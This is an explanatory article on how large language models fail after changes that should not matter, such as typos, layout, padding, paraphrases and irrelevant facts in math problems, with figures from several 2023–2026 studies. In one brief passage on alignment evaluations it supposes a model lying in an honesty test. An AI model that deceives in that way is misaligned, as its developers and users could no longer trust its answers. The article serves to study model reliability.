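# Brittleness of large language models and whether their developers understand how they fail

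## What brittleness is and what understanding a failure requires

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, for example by writing a reply to a question someone types. Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail after a change to its input or conditions that should not matter to the task. For instance, a language model can answer a question correctly and then get the same question wrong because of a typo, an extra sentence or a different layout.

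A question that spread on social media in February 2026 illustrates brittleness. A user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a small study of this one question, tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a short instruction to lay out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering. The model recommended driving in all 20 runs. When the same question came with that instruction inside a longer system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text), the model recommended driving in none of 20 runs. With another long system prompt, it did so in 6 of 20.

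### How a model produces an answer

Software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and passes the model a number for each, so the model never receives the letters themselves. The model uses the whole sequence to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

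The software usually picks the token at random, weighted by probability. If the model gives "drive" a probability of 60% and "walk" 40%, the software will pick "drive" in about six runs out of ten. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. As *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) explains, a value above zero lets one prompt produce varied responses; at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Setting it to zero removes the randomness, but a new wording that lowers "drive" from 51% to 49% then changes every run from right to wrong.

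Even at a temperature of zero, repeated runs can differ because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the hardware, the numerical precision and the number of requests that a server processes together. *Dating the Model* (2026) adds that some system prompts contain the current date, hidden from the tester, so the model's input changes from one day to the next.

The probabilities come from training, which runs in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples. For the first ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had human trainers write example conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant.

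In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs, the outputs are scored, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's trainers ranked alternative replies, and the company trained a separate "reward model" on those rankings to do the scoring. Each source of scores is called a reward signal, and a developer may combine several. A reward signal passes on whatever preferences the scorers have. OpenAI, for example, attributed ChatGPT's long-windedness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers.

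### What counts as brittleness, and what does not

Whether a failure counts as brittleness depends on which changes "should not matter". *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a workable test for edits to a prompt, meaning all the text that a model receives. An edit preserves meaning if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes no information needed to reach it. A typo normally passes, but changing the purpose of the trip from washing the car to buying a gift card fails, because walking then becomes the right answer. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of this kind to check whether a model changes its answer when it should. Changes outside the prompt also count, since further training on unrelated material or new server software can cause failures even when the prompt stays the same.

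Brittleness differs from low accuracy, since a model can be consistently wrong. Li and colleagues gave seven models the car-wash question in six phrasings and read the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. Six of the models gave the wrong answer, "walk", the higher probability in all six phrasings.

The opposite case, in which a model's score holds steady while its individual answers change, is harder to notice. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with known answers) and ran 13 models on them with random sampling switched off. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 38.3% on the original wording of one set of factual questions. It scored 38.4% when the researchers instead took its most common result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) across all the wordings of each question.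 Yet the two results differed on 14% of the questions, with gains and losses nearly cancelling out. Some rewordings may have changed a question's meaning, since human annotators agreed with the automatic check of meaning in only 92–98% of cases, but one faulty rewording will seldom change the most common result.

Brittleness is also distinct from difficulty. A model gets a hard question wrong however it is worded, so Romanou and colleagues measure brittleness as the share of variation in a model's correctness that comes from wording rather than from the questions. A model can fail because of wording even when it has the relevant knowledge. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, some models could answer an additional 30% of questions if a correct answer to any one rewording counted. More attempts give more chances for a lucky guess, though such a guess is improbable when the model has to write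 out a name or number with no options to choose from. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from 1,145 questions that hide an impossible premise among distracting figures. When asked again without the misleading task, models could often state the fact they had failed to apply. This evidence is somewhat weaker because the study probed only cases where the model had recognized the problem and complied anyway.

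Randomness between identical runs is the easiest thing to mistake for brittleness. Suppose that two models each answer one question ten times in each of two wordings:

| | Right answers, wording 1 | Right answers, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Model B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Suppose Model A is unreliable, answering a question correctly 80% of the time however it is worded, and Model B is brittle, always right with wording 1 and always wrong with wording 2. A benchmark that contains only wording 1 will rank B first, by 100% to 80%, although B will be right only half the time if users choose the two wordings equally often. Taking the majority answer of five runs raises A's accuracy to about 94%, but it doesn't help B, which gives the same wrong answer to wording 2 every time.

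A tester who runs each wording only once can easily confuse the two models. Model A will by chance get one wording right and the other wrong in 32% of such trials, and so look brittle. Romanou and colleagues treat their measure as an upper limit on the effect of wording because they ran each variant once.

Real models resemble both rows of the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved like Model B on the car wash. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes something similar in a task where models had to pick 20 genes from a fixed table. Some prompts produced very similar lists each time they were repeated, but two similar prompts could produce lists with little overlap. The two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of that gap may be legitimate. Answers to the same prompt also still vary at random. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) tested several models on 270 prompts, ten times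 each. GPT 5.5 answered consistently on 97.0% of the prompts and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. In one of the inconsistent cases, two runs of Claude contradicted each other about what HTTPS, the protocol behind the browser's padlock icon, guarantees.

Brittleness varies widely between models. In *Not What You Meant* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, reordering the rules changed frontier models' answers on 0–15% of problems and three open models' answers on 54–67%.

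A failure mode is a distinct, recurring way in which a system goes wrong, as opposed to a single error. For example, one recommendation to walk to the car wash is an error. Li and colleagues found a failure mode behind it when they tested 14 models on several types of hidden constraint. The models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, answering 61.5% of questions correctly on average, compared with 82–93% for the other types.

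### Expert systems and image classifiers

Researchers were already criticizing software as brittle in the 1980s, before large language models existed. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, applied the word to expert systems, programs that used hand-written rules in a narrow field. He called them brittle because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not recognize their own limitations. His example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis and performed on a par with specialists. If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy noted that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, extended the criticism to large software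 in general, which they found brittle when faced with problems its builders had not foreseen.

Like MYCIN, language models are poor at recognizing their limits, but their failures occur in different places. MYCIN failed at the edge of its subject, and a physician could learn roughly where that edge was, whereas a language model fails on questions that are interspersed with ones it answers correctly. Phrasing was also unlikely to cause errors in MYCIN, because its users typed only single words or standard phrases.

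Image classifiers, which learn to label pictures from examples, can fail even on inputs within their domain. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a network that labeled a photograph correctly could mislabel it after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. Faghih and colleagues apply the same standard to language. A reliable model *f* should give the same answer to a question *x* and to a rewording *T*(*x*) that keeps its meaning, so that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*T*(*x*)).

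The parallel is limited because Szegedy's team computed pixel changes that would produce an error, while Faghih and colleagues changed the answers with rewordings that weren't designed to do so. Text also has no equivalent of an invisible pixel change. Readers can see every edit to a sentence and may dispute whether it preserved the meaning, which is why researchers who study rewording put so much effort into checking their paraphrases.

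### Why ordinary debugging does not transfer

To fix a bug, a programmer reproduces the failure, finds the faulty line of code, changes it and reruns the tests. MYCIN could be fixed the same way because its knowledge base consisted of rules, each pairing a pattern with an action, and the program could show the physician how it reached its advice. Someone who disliked the cholera advice could find the rule that produced it and write a better one.

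A language model's tendency to recommend walking short distances comes from training, which adjusted billions of parameters that each take part in many unrelated outputs. Nobody wrote a rule for it, so there is no line of code to inspect. The failure also may not recur when someone tries to reproduce it, because of random sampling and rounding. Ordinary debugging methods still work on the software around the model.

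Repairs are hard to confirm, as the car-wash question shows. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question alone, and it answered correctly in none of 20 runs. Adding an instruction to lay out the situation, task, action and result raised the success rate to 85%, which looked like a fix. The follow-up on Sonnet 4.6 put the same instruction inside longer prompts, and the success rate fell to between 0% and 30%. Both studies are small and the model version changed between them, but success with one prompt was still poor evidence of success with another.

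### Five questions about a failure

Without a faulty line to point to, "the developer understands the failure" can mean several things, and five questions help to keep them apart:

1. Did anyone foresee the failure?
2. Did the developer catch it before release?
3. Did anyone know how often it occurred?
4. Did anyone find the cause?
5. Did the repair hold?

Predicting a failure shows more understanding when the prediction is specific enough to test. OpenAI warned in its 2022 post that ChatGPT might claim not to know an answer and then give it correctly after the question was slightly rephrased. That warning predicted brittleness in general but did not identify which questions would trigger it. Frequency here means how often the behavior occurs in real use after release. A benchmark like that of Wu and colleagues cannot measure this, because they selected items that made models fail. "Cause"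 has at least two meanings: the event in training or engineering that produced the behavior, and the computation inside the model that carries it out. Researchers disagree about how much knowledge of either counts as understanding.

It is possible to have one of these answers without another, as happened with the antipsychotic drug clozapine. It went on sale in Europe in the early 1970s. The first report that it could cause agranulocytosis, a collapse in the white blood cells that fight infection, came from Finland in 1975. According to *Distinctive pattern of neutrophil count change in clozapine-associated, life-threatening agranulocytosis*, a fuller count found ten cases among about 3,000 Finnish patients, seven of them fatal. The manufacturer withdrew the drug and later brought it back with strict blood monitoring.

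Physicians now know well how often clozapine causes agranulocytosis. *Clozapine-induced agranulocytosis* reports a rate of 0.8% within a year in a classic American study, and 0.38% among more than 99,000 patients in a monitoring registry. Monitoring has largely worked, and *Can lithium be used in the setting of clozapine commencement* puts deaths linked to low white-cell counts at 0.013% of treated patients. The mechanism is still only partly understood. Researchers suspect a mix of toxic, immune and genetic factors, but *Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias* notes that genetic tests do not yet predict the reaction well enough for clinical use. Physicians can therefore state and manage the risk for a thousand patients without knowing which of them will fall ill.

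## Typos, spacing and layout: the same question in a different form

The simplest way to expose brittleness is to reformat a question or add typos without changing its meaning. Outside researchers have measured the effect in many models, though they used test questions rather than everyday prompts.

### Early measurements

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied layout alone. A classification prompt might label its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:". The researchers kept the words the same and generated equivalent layouts by changing the capitalization of the labels, the punctuation after them, the spacing between the parts and the numbering style. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and calculated the spread, which is a model's accuracy with the best layout minus its accuracy with the worst.

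The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B. The median is the better guide to a typical task, though it may understate the spread because a sample of ten layouts can miss the best and worst ones. Larger models were still sensitive to layout, as were models given more solved examples in the prompt or extra training in following instructions.

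Layout could also change which of two models scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a different layout about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals both leads were statistically significant, so most were probably not due to chance. Sclar and colleagues found that a layout that suits one model may not suit another, so agreeing on one standard layout would not make such comparisons fair.

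Errica, Sanvito and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two measures for developers who build classification software on a language model. Sensitivity is how much the model's predictions change when the prompt is rephrased. Developers can calculate it without knowing the correct answers, so a company could measure it on unsorted customer emails. Consistency is how much the predictions vary across rephrasings for items of the same class, for example whether the model treats all complaints similarly. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) notes that, in tests on models including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, the two measures helped identify hard examples and problematic classes.

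These measures help a developer find unstable answers but, unlike Brittlebench, do not separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the questions.

### How Brittlebench separates wording from difficulty

Romanou and colleagues, who work at Meta, the Swiss university EPFL and Northeastern University, take existing benchmarks and alter the questions. The figures below come from their revision of 23 October 2026. They use four kinds of change:

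- Word-level edits: typos, extra spaces, split words, merged words, and missing function words such as "of".
- Padding: five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added context: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrase: GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrites the question with different vocabulary, with different syntax or without restrictions.

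Some of these edits are more severe than they sound. In the main experiments, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, and runs of up to ten extra spaces are inserted after about one character in ten. The headline results therefore show how models handle badly garbled text and provide little evidence about the effect of a single typo. In a separate test on two large open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos rose.

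Garbling on this scale could destroy a question's meaning, so the researchers checked the edits most likely to do so: typos, missing function words, merged words and split words. For every pairing of edit and benchmark, three experts compared 35 altered questions with the originals, and GPT-5 compared 100. GPT-5 flagged lost information in only 5 of 2,400 questions, and its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time. The losses came from edits to words essential to the question's logic, such as "greater than". However, the experts and GPT-5 had the original next to the altered version, and a garbled sentence is much easier to read for someone who already knows what it should say. The true share of damaged questions may therefore be higher than 0.2%.

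The altered questions come from eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two are HumanEval (writing code) and GSM8K (math word problems). The researchers tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families.

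Their measure of brittleness starts from a table of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the model answered correctly. Here is a table for two questions in four wordings:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Variance measures how far the entries lie from their average. For ones and zeros with average *p*, it equals *p*(1 − *p*), so it is zero when all answers are right or all are wrong and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half are right. The total variance splits exactly into two parts:

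total variance = variance of the questions' averages + average of the variances within questions

The model in this example is right in six of eight cases, so its average is 0.75 and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The questions' averages, 1 and 0.5, each lie 0.25 from 0.75, so the item part is 0.25² = 0.0625. The prompt part is the average of the variances within each question, 0 and 0.25, which is 0.125. Brittleness is the prompt part divided by the total, 0.125 / 0.1875, so two thirds of the variation in this model's correctness comes from the wording. The other third comes from the difference in difficulty between the questions.

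### How much accuracy the models lost

The table gives each model's accuracy on the unaltered multiple-choice questions and the percentage points it lost to the most damaging edit of each kind.

| Model | Unaltered accuracy (%) | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
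| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits lowered every model's score by 6.5 to 9.4 points. These are worst cases, and milder edits did far less damage. Extra spaces around punctuation, for example, lowered Claude's score by only 0.2 points. Paraphrases did little damage except to GPT-5, and they raised the scores of two Llama models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by standardizing their language. If so, the paraphrase column understates the effect of the more varied rewordings that people produce.

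Padding gave the strangest results because it leaves every word of the question intact. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, about what random guessing would score on four-option questions. The same marks lowered Qwen 8B's accuracy from 78.5% to 62.0% but Qwen 4B's only from 75.7% to 68.5%, which put the smaller model ahead of the larger one. Padding with spaces raised Claude's accuracy by 1.5 points.

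Larger models held up somewhat better against word-level edits. In the Qwen family, the loss shrank from 9.3 points at 4 billion parameters to 7.5 at 32 billion. Llama 3.1 8B lost about a fifth of the answers it had previously got right, and Llama 3.1 70B lost about a ninth. The pattern did not hold for padding, where Qwen 8B lost more than twice as much as Qwen 4B.

Changes like these matter to anyone who chooses a model from a ranking. A single kind of edit changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between two models with nearly equal scores. Romanou and colleagues measured how much the order changed with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0.94 when two neighbors among six models swap places. With no solved examples in the prompt, the correlation averaged 0.82 for typos, equivalent to about three such swaps,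 and 0.67 for quotation marks. Rankings were steadier when the prompt included solved examples.

The effects were larger on HumanEval and GSM8K, where the model writes out its answer. Word-level edits cut Qwen 32B's success rate on HumanEval from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model had copied split words from the prompt into its program, so a variable called "number" became "numbe r" and the code would not run. This is weak evidence of brittleness, because spacing inside a variable name is part of a programming task's content, and editing it arguably changes the task. The GSM8K result is stronger evidence, because padding lowered Qwen 32B's accuracy from 65.1% to 20.5% with no sign of similar copying.

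### How to read the brittleness scores

Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in correctness for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are shares of a total variance that shrinks as a model improves, so they don't mean that a quarter of Claude's answers depend on how the user phrases the question.

Suppose one model always answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one right in half of its wordings. Its brittleness score is about 50%, because that one question causes half of the model's small total variance. Suppose a weaker model is always right on 45 questions, always wrong on 45 and unstable on 10. Its score is only 10%, although ten times as many of its answers depend on wording. The number of unstable questions is therefore a better guide than the score to how often rephrasing will change an answer.

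The same arithmetic applies to whole-benchmark scores. Wording caused more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation: many models have mastered the content and now differ mainly in how well they cope with altered wording. Guessing could produce the same pattern, because a model that does not know the answer may pick a different option for each wording. Marking answers only as right or wrong cannot distinguish the two explanations, and it misses edits that change one wrong answer to another.

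GPT-5's results need particular caution. The researchers ran it with minimal reasoning, and it scored below Qwen 4B on unaltered questions, so its scores are doubtful as a measure of its ability. Its losses also differed greatly between benchmarks. When the researchers recalculated the average loss from word-level edits on random resamples of the six benchmarks, the 95% interval was 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude, so we can't tell from these data which of the two is more brittle. The researchers also ran each variant only once, which leaves random noise in the scores, and none of the models is newer than 2025.

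Reasoning step by step may let a model reconstruct a garbled question before answering it. When Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning reduced the loss of accuracy by only about a seventh, though the improvement was statistically significant. The three most damaging word-level edits lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%). GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the written reasoning as slightly worse when the question contained errors, which may be why reasoning helped so little.

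Claude's accuracy on unaltered questions was 92% in the reasoning test but 78.6% in the main comparison, possibly because the reasoning test left out questions where the software could not find an answer in the model's output. If so, some of the losses in the main table may come from answers in an unexpected format rather than from wrong choices. The distinction makes little difference to a company whose software reads those answers, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know whether a typo disrupts a model's reasoning.

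Brittlebench also does not answer the third of the five questions, how often the failure occurs in real use. To estimate that rate, a developer would need to know how common and how severe each kind of user error is, and then test models on a sample of real prompts, including some that combine errors as users do. Combined edits can lower accuracy much more than single edits. Some pairs lowered Qwen 8B's accuracy on MMLU by about 45%, and the result depended on which edit came first.

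### Wording in tests of a model's conduct

Brittlebench covers tests of ability, where each question has a correct answer. The same problem is harder in alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A test of honesty may put a model in a few invented situations, each described in one way. If the model lies, repeating the same prompt will not show whether it tends to lie in such situations or only reacted to a particular phrase.

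*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models which of two things they would deal with first, for instance when rain starts to fall on an unframed watercolor and on a dog in a waterproof coat. To check whether the wording affected the answers, the researchers had 262 of these prompts paraphrased, ran each paraphrase four times and compared the answers with those to the original. They found no statistically reliable shift in the priorities of any of the four models.

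This is evidence that rewording need not change a model's behavior, and it fits Brittlebench's finding that most models handle paraphrases well. However, the study compared overall rates, which can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions, as Faghih and colleagues found with factual questions. The study also used only paraphrases that two automated judges had accepted, and the researchers warn that other rewordings could still have an effect.

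### Whether people react in the same way

Survey researchers have long known that question wording and option order affect people's answers. If people are also brittle, a model's brittleness might be a human trait it picked up from human writing, and it would be odd to call that a defect. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) tested this idea by giving people and five open-weight models the same altered instructions. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text was and to name the emotion in it. Ten people answered each combination of text and instruction, and each model answered 100 times.

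The researchers compared the answers to each altered instruction with the answers to the original using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same proportions and grows the more the proportions differ. People averaged 0.32 and the models 0.22. The higher human figure may not mean that people are more brittle, because ten answers give a much rougher picture of the proportions than a hundred. The human figure would be well above zero even if nobody reacted to the changes.

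It is fairer to compare how much the figure varies across alterations, since the small sample affects all the human figures similarly. The standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for the models, which hardly reacted to some alterations and reacted strongly to others. Reversing the order of the answer labels gave Mixtral, a French open-weight model, a figure of 0.48 on the offensiveness task, while the human figure for the same change was 0.32, equal to the human average.

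People reacted to some alterations. Significance tests found a difference in 8 of 18 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one. Most of the eight involved new answer labels, added definitions or a request to state one's confidence, which arguably change the task. That explanation is less convincing for the reversed labels in the offensiveness task and the misspelled labels in the emotion task.

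The objection therefore has some force when a question has no correct answer, but less against Brittlebench, whose questions have one. If a person who knows the answer to a science question marks the wrong option because of five quotation marks, that is a mistake, and it isn't acceptable in software just because people make it too. We don't know how often people would make such mistakes. Li, Papay and Klinger did not test people on factual questions, and typos in half the words of a text would probably lower human scores too.

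Even if people and models were equally brittle on average, the consequences would differ. Ten annotators have different quirks, which partly cancel out when their answers are combined, whereas a model that reliably fails on one wording gives the same wrong answer to every user who types it.

### A proposed cause

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why two wordings with the same meaning get different answers. Each layer of a model passes on a list of numbers, called a hidden state, that represents the text so far. If two wordings produced the same hidden state in the final layer, the model would give the same probabilities for the next token. Liu and Chu therefore measured the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts in each layer.

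In an image classifier studied for comparison, the internal representations of pictures of the same class grew closer together through most of the layers, so different photographs of a cat ended up with similar representations. In language models, the representations of equivalent prompts moved apart. The distance between them in Llama 3.2 3B grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones.

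A formula connects this distance to the model's answer. For small differences between hidden states, approximately:

change in the log-probability of the right answer ≤ slope × distance

The slope is how much the log-probability changes for a small change in the hidden state. If the slope is 0.01 and the distance is 70, the log-probability can change by up to 0.7, which is enough to cut a probability from 60% to 30%. If the distance were close to zero, the answer could hardly change. Liu and Chu found that within each family of models, those with a higher value for this limit also tended to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

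The account also fits the pattern of damage in Brittlebench. Liu and Chu compared three kinds of edit and found that typos moved the hidden state furthest, changes to spacing and punctuation less, and paraphrases least. They attribute this to how software splits text into tokens. A typo can break a familiar word into several unfamiliar pieces, whereas a paraphrase that swaps one word for another leaves most tokens unchanged, even though it looks like the bigger change to a human reader.

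Parts of the argument are weaker. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a large distance allows the answer to change but doesn't guarantee that it will. The formula is also an approximation that holds only for small distances, and 70 may not be small. The comparison with image classifiers is uneven too. Liu and Chu rescaled the classifier's hidden states to a standard length, which means no two can be more than 2 apart. They can't have done this for the language model, where the distance was 70. Some of the growth in distance could therefore come from the numbers in the hidden states getting larger from layer to layer, rather than from the two prompts' hidden states becoming less alike.

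The most direct evidence is an experiment by Liu and Chu, who forced the hidden states of two equivalent prompts to be identical at a chosen layer and found that the models became less sensitive to wording. This confirms that the effect of wording passes through the hidden states, which is expected because the later layers have little other input. The experiment does not explain why training fails to give equivalent prompts similar hidden states, and it tested only small models, with at most 4 billion parameters.

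This explains why typos tend to do more harm than paraphrases, but a developer can't use it to predict which questions a given typo will affect, or to explain why quotation marks hurt Qwen 8B more than Qwen 4B.

### Attempts at repair

Writing better prompts is one way to reduce the problem. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analyzed 132,000 variations and found that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable when their style changed. The stable prompts tended to use the subject's technical terms and state explicitly what the model should do. Part of the link between performance and stability may be arithmetic, because a prompt that gets correct answers almost every time has a score with little room to vary.

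Another way is to ask the model the same question in several wordings and combine the answers. This doesn't require changing the model, but each extra wording requires another run, and the model itself is still sensitive to wording.

Training could in principle remove the sensitivity itself. The obvious method is to fine-tune a model on many wordings of each question to teach it to give the same answer to all of them. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (University of Potsdam, 2026), Sadrieh examined why this works less well than hoped. For each wording, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which determines the direction and size of the adjustment to each parameter. Standard training averages the gradients. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings produced adjustments in opposite directions, and that averaging cancelled about a fifth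 of the total adjustment.

His remedy adapts a technique for merging separately trained models. Suppose three wordings call for changes of +0.3, +0.2 and −0.2 to one parameter. Their average is +0.1. One version of the method drops very small changes, finds the prevailing direction and averages only the changes that agree with it. Here it averages +0.3 and +0.2 to get +0.25, so the third wording doesn't shrink the update.

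Sadrieh tested this on four models from two families. Applying it to all of a model's parameters nearly halved the variation in results across wordings of the same example, with little loss of overall accuracy. Adding more wordings to the training data raised accuracy the most but did not reliably reduce that variation. A developer who looked only at the average score would therefore choose the method that leaves the model more brittle.

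The thesis also helps explain why no single prompt style solves the problem. On average, 54% of the variation in an example's results came from the interaction between the wording and that example. A wording that helped with one question hurt with another, and few wordings were best or worst throughout.

Sadrieh also tested two more elaborate methods from earlier research. One penalizes the model during training whenever its answers to equivalent wordings differ. The other pushes the hidden states of equivalent wordings closer together, which should help if Liu and Chu's account is right. Both methods improved results on data like the training data, but not on the test data.

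## Changed numbers and irrelevant sentences in simple problems

Besides changing a question's form with typos and odd layouts, a tester can change its content in ways that should not matter. School arithmetic suits this well because the right answer to each new version is easy to calculate. Researchers at Apple tested 25 models this way in 2024 and took the errors as a sign that language models do not really reason.

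### Making many problems out of one

GSM8K, one of the benchmarks used in Brittlebench, is a public collection of more than 8,000 school math problems. Its questions may have entered models' training data, so a high score could partly reflect memorization. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) therefore turned 100 of the questions into templates for generating new ones.

One question is about a collection of 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The answer is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. The template replaces the numbers with variables:

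balls = total − blocks − animals − rings

Software then draws new numbers from fixed ranges, keeps only combinations that make sense, and changes the names. For example, if 60 of 250 toys are blocks, 40 are animals and 50 are rings, the remaining 100 are balls. The researchers made 50 versions of each question, for a total of 5,000 problems that need the same steps as the originals.

The researchers also made harder sets of problems by adding conditions that affect the answer, such as a discount on large phone bills. Another set, GSM-NoOp (for "no operation"), adds a statement that looks relevant but changes nothing. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice as many as on Friday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The GSM-NoOp version mentions that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average, which doesn't change the total. OpenAI's o1-mini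 and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted those five from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

The table shows the accuracy of six of the models, in percent. The two o1 models were OpenAI's first "reasoning models", trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant conditions | One irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
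| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

Changing the names and numbers had little effect on most of these models, but adding the irrelevant statement made all of them much less accurate. The statement lowered accuracy more than adding two relevant conditions did, so the extra length alone can't explain the errors.

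### From errors to "pattern matching"

Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that the models imitate solution steps from their training data. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who reasons through a problem solves it just as well with other names and numbers, because the steps are the same.
2. Someone who reasons leaves out facts that have no bearing on the answer.
3. The models' accuracy fell when the numbers changed, and fell steeply when an irrelevant fact appeared.
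4. Imitation explains both results. A model trained on many problems in which the word "discount" called for a multiplication will multiply whether or not the problem requires it.

The researchers hypothesized that the models match patterns and do not reason formally. Formal reasoning applies the same valid steps to every problem of the same form, so even one lapse counts against it. This standard is stricter than the everyday sense of reasoning, which allows for occasional mistakes.

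Mirzadeh and colleagues also placed eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant fact, before the question. Some weak models improved a lot, but several stronger ones did no better than before, which the researchers took as a sign of a deep fault. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) points out that this result might suggest the opposite, because a good pattern matcher should have copied the eight solutions and ignored the kiwis' size.

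### Did new numbers really lower the scores?

Ivanova and colleagues mainly disputed the claim that accuracy fell when the numbers changed. Each model's original score came from only 100 questions, which leaves a wide margin of error. Microsoft's Phi-3.5 mini got 88 right, which is consistent with a true success rate between about 80% and 93%. Its 82.1% on the new versions is within that range. When each model's results were analyzed separately, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant change. The combined results provided weak evidence of a decline.

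Chance can explain the variation in scores among the 50 sets of new versions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had also found striking. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of about 4, so most scores will fall between 71 and 87. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1%, and its scores had a standard deviation of 3.

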